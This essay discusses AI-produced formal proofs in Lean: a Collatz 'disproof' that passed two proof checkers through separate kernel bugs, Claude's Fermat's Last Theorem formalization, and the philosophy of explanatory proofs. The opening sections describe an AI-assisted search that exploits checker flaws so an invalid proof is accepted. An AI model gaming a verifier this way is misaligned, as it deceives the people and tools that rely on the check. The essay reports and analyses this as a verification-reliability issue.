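### The Collatz "disproof"

All of this assumes that the kernel accepts only valid proofs. In July 2026 it accepted an invalid one.

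According to the Collatz conjecture, you can start with any positive whole number and eventually reach 1 by repeatedly halving the number if it is even, or multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, produced with help from AI. It contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it.

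The disproof depended on a bug in Lean's kernel. Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that has no valid proof. The shorter proof didn't involve the Collatz conjecture, which showed that the fault lay in Lean. Anyone with a proof of "False" could use it to derive any theorem, just as they could from 0 = 1. Lean's developers wrote a fix within an hour of the report, according to their postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

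The bug was in how Lean handles definitions of new types. A type can contain copies of itself inside another structure, as when a tree's branches form a list of smaller trees. To process such a definition, the kernel creates an auxiliary type. If the outer structure had a parameter that none of its parts mentioned, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type and the kernel never checked it, so it could contain an expression that broke the rules.

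A mathematician writing ordinary Lean code was very unlikely to run into this bug. Another part of Lean checks such expressions before they reach the kernel, so the disproof needed a special program to send its definition directly to the kernel. The mistake was in the kernel's code, and the logical rules that Lean is built on were sound. But Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notes for the corrected version, warns that the bug worked even against comparator, a tool for validating Lean proofs from untrusted sources.

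### What a second kernel adds

One protection is to check the same proof with another kernel written by different people. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda did not have this bug, but an earlier version accepted the Collatz disproof because it failed to check a type's name in a different kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had reported that problem, and the fix came out a week before the report about Lean's kernel.

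The disproof got past two kernels by exploiting two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel never checked the hidden expression, and the old version of nanoda wrongly approved it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested another explanation, that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

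A second kernel protects very well against accidental errors, because a mistaken proof would pass only if both programs had flaws that let through the same mistake. It protects less well when a model searches for anything the checkers will accept, because the model can look for a flaw in one and then in the other. Even so, this proof needed both bugs to exist at the same time, and the current version of either program would have rejected it. The developers advise people who check untrusted proofs to keep both programs up to date.

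How much a second kernel adds also depends on whether its author designed it independently. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had copied that part of the design. Although lean4lean was a separate program, it was not an independent check for this kind of error.

A formal proof is a file, so if the checker turns out to have a bug, anyone can run the proof again on the corrected version. Most other evidence lacks this advantage. A valid proof will normally pass, and one that depended on the bug will fail. OpenAI released its 722 papers more than two months after the fix, so anyone who compiles their Lean code with a current version avoids this bug.

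### Equations and fluids

Even a perfect kernel would establish only that a conclusion follows from its premises. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem shows why this matters outside mathematics. Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the equations can include an external force such as gravity. The Clay Institute's official description of the problem, from 2000, allows a solution to use such a force, and OpenAI's proof uses one, so it settles the problem as the institute worded it.

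Most specialists had been working on the version without an external force. They wanted to know whether a fluid's own motion could make the equations blow up. On 18 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot be used to settle that question, because the blow-up disappears when the force is removed. The method works only with a precisely contrived force unlike any in nature. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem is settled but "the most important problem is unsolved".

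Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed this objection, because the formal statement correctly expresses one of the versions the institute allowed, and choosing between them is a judgment about which question is worth answering.

Lean also cannot test whether a real fluid obeys the equations. The theorem establishes that if a fluid follows them exactly and this force acts on it, its speed becomes infinite. No real fluid can flow infinitely fast, so either nothing can produce such a force, or the equations stop describing the fluid before the blow-up, or both. Physicists would have to study real fluids to find out which.

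## Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines: proof without explanation

On 4 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Number theorists had long accepted the proof Andrew Wiles published in 1995, so the theorem's truth was not in doubt.

Wiles's proof was not easy to check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts that Wiles presented a first version in lectures in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles spent a year repairing it, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor. The published proof was 129 pages long and relied on many earlier results.

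### How Claude built the proof

The Lean proof follows Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's argument. In rough outline, the argument starts by supposing that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p.

1. The three numbers then define an equation called a Frey curve.
2. Wiles's argument shows that this curve is "modular", meaning that it corresponds to a modular form, a function with a great deal of symmetry.
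3. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet's then implies that there is a related modular form of a very simple type.
4. No form of that type exists, so the three numbers can't exist either.

This argument covers primes from 17 upwards. An earlier Lean project had already dealt with every odd prime below 37.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that dozens of copies of Claude worked in parallel on Prove2Me, a platform that records each statement and the other statements its proof relies on. Attempts without the platform had failed because the copies lost track of the project. People sometimes suggested priorities, but they wrote no mathematics, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The result has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of code, over five times as many lines as Mathlib.

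Prove2Me checked each proof separately, taking the statements it relied on as given, and marked a theorem "proved" only once those statements had been proved too. Lean had therefore never checked the whole argument at once, so the team, working outside the platform, recompiled everything and then built it as a single Lean project, in which a theorem can use only what comes before it. The build used only Lean's three standard axioms, and the second kernel, nanoda, also accepted the proof.

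Anthropic also asked Kevin Buzzard to look at the code. He had been leading a project at Imperial College London since 2024 to formalize the theorem. He recounts on Xena that when his machine ran out of memory, he told the company he could make no claims about the code until he saw it compile. Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In *FLT* (2026), he reports that the code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, and that it passed. He depended on the company for the hardware, but the code is public, so anyone with a similar machine can repeat the test.

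### What the formal version added

Buzzard said that we learn "essentially nothing" mathematically from the work. He had been 99.9% sure that the theorem's proof was right, and most number theorists had been completely sure. Afterwards he said he was 100% sure, according to 张 (2026), in *AI仅用11天完成费马大定理形式化证明，数学证明进入机器验证时代？*, an article in a Chinese science newspaper.

There is little doubt that Lean checked the right theorem. Louadi's *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) distinguishes whether a proof is valid, whether its formal statement means what people intended, and whether the result matters. Only validity can be left to a machine. Ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 contained 218 purpose-built definitions, and an expert would have to read them all to check what the statements mean. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easier to check because it mentions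 only whole numbers, powers and addition. An unusual definition of a modular form in Claude's proof wouldn't weaken the theorem, because the theorem's statement doesn't use it.

Claude proved the intermediate theorems, named after Wiles, Ribet and others, only in the special cases the argument needed. According to the project's documentation, none of them "should be cited as a formalisation of the general classical theorem". So the Lean code verifies one proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but not everything in Wiles's and Ribet's papers.

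Buzzard was excited mainly by what the method could do elsewhere. Some papers in his field assume results that are "known to the experts", and a formal proof would show exactly what those results are. The extra certainty also matters more across a whole literature than for one famous theorem. If each of 1,000 results had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one was wrong would be

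1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

### What a reader cannot get from the code

The proof has about 10.5 million lines, excluding automatically generated boilerplate. Reading it at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take more than seven years.

Even a patient reader would learn little about why the proof works. Anthropic removed the comments before publication because they mixed mathematics with bookkeeping. The supporting lemmas have machine-made names. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word repeats of one in another file, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. When Anthropic asked Claude to assess the proof two weeks later, Claude described the code as "not readable as mathematics".

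The timeline includes an example of what the comments might have contained. One statement excludes the prime 2. Claude reasoned in its working notes that for larger primes, a simple piece of data called the trace is enough to identify the objects being compared. Someone reading the published code would see the condition but have to work out the reason for it.

Hamami and Morris (2023), in *Understanding in Mathematics*, propose that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it. The four-step outline above is part of such a plan. A reader could confirm that any line of the code follows from earlier ones without any idea of the plan. Anthropic supplies a written walk-through and pages for browsing the code, but a reader who wants to really understand the argument would do better to start with the 1995 account.

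### Two proofs of one formula

A much smaller example shows that even a short, readable proof may fail to explain. The sum of the first n whole numbers is

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

Mathematical induction proves this in two steps. The formula is right for n = 1, since 1 × 2/2 = 1. Now suppose it is right for some number k. Adding the next term gives

k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2

which is the formula for k + 1. So it is right for 2, hence for 3, and so on.

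The other proof pairs the terms. For n = 5, write the sum forwards and then backwards:

```
1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5
5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1
```

Each column adds up to 6, because the top number rises by 1 whenever the bottom one falls by 1. The five columns total 30, which counts the sum twice, so the sum is 15. In general, there are n columns that each add up to n + 1, so the sum is n(n + 1)/2.

Both arguments are valid, but only the pairing shows where n(n + 1)/2 comes from. The induction starts with the formula and confirms it. Its second step would work just as well for the false formula n(n + 1)/2 + 7, which also grows by k + 1 when n goes from k to k + 1. Only the check at n = 1 rules that formula out.

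In *Some pedagogical aspects of proof* (1990), mathematics education researcher Gila Hanna used this sum to distinguish proofs that only prove from proofs that also explain. She argued that teachers should prefer explanatory proofs where they can.

The philosopher Mark Steiner (1999), in *Sum of the first n positive integers*, says that an explanatory proof shows "why, and not merely that", and can be adapted to related cases while keeping the same idea. The pairing proof passes this test. When 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19 is written above its reverse, every column adds up to 22, so the sum is 5 × 22/2 = 55. With the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, the columns add up to 26, 20, 18, 20 and 26, and the method fails. This shows that the formula depends on the terms being equally spaced. *Explanatory Proofs in Mathematics* (Weber and Verhoeven, 2002) describes Steiner's original 1978 version of the test,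 which requires a proof to make it evident that the result depends on a "characterizing property" of something the theorem mentions.

Steiner thought that proofs by induction about whole numbers usually fail the test, because one normally has to know the theorem before starting the proof. For example, if the first n odd numbers are written in order, with the same numbers reversed underneath, each of the n columns adds up to 2n. The two rows therefore total 2n², and the sum of the first n odd numbers is n². Induction could also prove this formula, but only after someone had suggested it.

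### Is the difference real?

Philosophers disagree about whether proofs by induction explain the theorems they prove. Lange (2013) argues that they generally don't, and his argument doesn't rely on Steiner's test. Instead of starting at n = 1, we could check the formula at n = 5 and work both upwards and downwards. If the usual induction explains the formula, the case n = 1 helps to explain the case n = 5. But the version starting at n = 5 would have an equal claim to explain the formula, so n = 5 would also help to explain n = 1. Lange rejects such circular explanations.

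Lange also quotes James Robert Brown, who holds the opposite view, that induction is more explanatory than a picture because the step from one number to the next best characterises the natural numbers. On that view, starting at 1 is more natural than starting at 5, so the circularity doesn't arise. Hoeltje, Schnieder and Steinberg reject one argument against the idea that inductions can explain, and give the idea a qualified defence.

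Lean gives the sceptic another argument. In a Zulip Chat Archive (2025) discussion of how to prove this formula without induction, one user suggested the reversal trick, but others pointed out that Lean would still use induction somewhere. The proof has to justify the dots in "1 + 2 + … + n" and the claim that reversing a sum of any length leaves the total unchanged. If both proofs contain an induction when written out in full, a sceptic may conclude that "explanatory" describes only how a reader feels. Trout's warning about the sense of understanding would then apply to proofs as well.

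That conclusion goes too far. Someone who has learned the pairing proof can add 3 + 7 + 11 + 15 + 19 without being told a formula, and a teacher could test whether students who learned only the induction can do the same. This holds even though the dots hide an induction. But the test measures what a proof enables a reader to do, so the same proof may explain more to one reader than to another.

The example also shows that understanding a proof is different from understanding why its result is true. The induction has a clear plan, which is to show that both sides start equal and grow by the same amount, so by Hamami and Morris's standard a reader can understand it completely. The reader may still wonder why the formula is true. A reader working only from the 13 million lines of code would struggle even to find the plan.

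### Reliability or understanding?

The geometer William Thurston thought that mathematicians' success depends on whether their work helps people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics" (quoted in Avigad, 2026, *Mathematical Understanding*), not on filling a quota of theorems. By that measure, Wiles's proof was a great success and the Lean version has so far added little.

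Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the consistency and reliability of mathematics first, with good reason. 张 reports that the reviewers of his computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. The formal proof that settled the matter took about 20 work-years. By Hales's standard the Fermat proof is clearly valuable, and how quickly it was produced may matter more than the theorem. But reliability can't be the only aim, or mathematicians would have no reason to prefer the pairing proof to the proof by induction.

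Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts. He would say he knows a result only after he has studied it and convinced himself. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. Lean mechanises the sceptic's part, but Friedman finds its certificate an unsatisfying substitute for one from a human.

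His standard, applied strictly, means that nobody knows Fermat's Last Theorem through the Lean proof, since nobody will study all of it. It also means that most mathematicians didn't know the theorem before, because they relied on the specialists who had read Wiles. The Lean proof added a different authority to the one they already trusted. A human reviewer may overlook a gap because the conclusion seems right, while a bug in Lean's kernel could let a flawed proof through. Because the two checks would usually fail for different reasons, together they support the theorem better than either does alone. Friedman is still right that neither gives an outsider any insight into why the theorem holds.

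De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, where they say a proof has to be shareable and intelligible and give people insight. By that definition, Claude's code isn't a proof. The induction may not be one either, if Steiner and Lange are right that it gives no insight into why the formula holds, yet mathematicians accept inductions as proofs every day. It seems clearer to call the code a proof that explains very little.

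DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that separating solving from understanding leaves "dead logical artifacts". They think people come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and generalising its proof, and that human attention for this is scarce. Their target is OpenAI's 722 papers, and the objection has less force against the Fermat proof, since mathematicians had spent three decades absorbing the argument before Claude formalized it. But the code does have the problem they fear. Hardly anyone will read it, yet it needs a lot of maintenance, and 5,672 of its proof files had to be repaired individually after one update of Lean and Mathlib.

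### Does formalizing produce understanding?

Filippo Nuccio, a mathematician who helps maintain Mathlib, thinks that formalizing mathematics can be a way of understanding it. In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), also on Proofs and Prompts, he explains that a published argument can rarely be copied directly into Lean. Its definitions may have the wrong level of generality, or repeated arguments may hide a common pattern. The person formalizing it has to think about how to state things before writing any code, and the finished code records that thinking. *Formal Proof* gives an example from Isabelle, another proof assistant, in which the informal proof of a theorem about information "benefited substantially" from being formalized.

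Nuccio limits his claim to "bare-hand" formalization and says it has very little to do with AI. The Fermat proof suggests he is right. Much of the benefit he describes goes to the person who does the thinking, and no person did the thinking here. Claude's notes do contain some of this kind of work. Copies of Claude found false statements, noticed unnecessary assumptions and identified which of two arguments by the mathematician Barry Mazur the proof had used. But most of those notes are missing from the published code, which has the faults Nuccio expects formalization to remove, with theorems in restricted forms and the same lemma proved repeatedly.

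A person could still learn from machine-written code by reorganising it. According to Claude's assessment, mathematicians might use parts of the proof as a worked reference when they add general versions to Mathlib. Buzzard is also continuing his project, which follows a more modern proof. He has promised his funders a document that lets people explore the argument, and he doubts Anthropic will write one.
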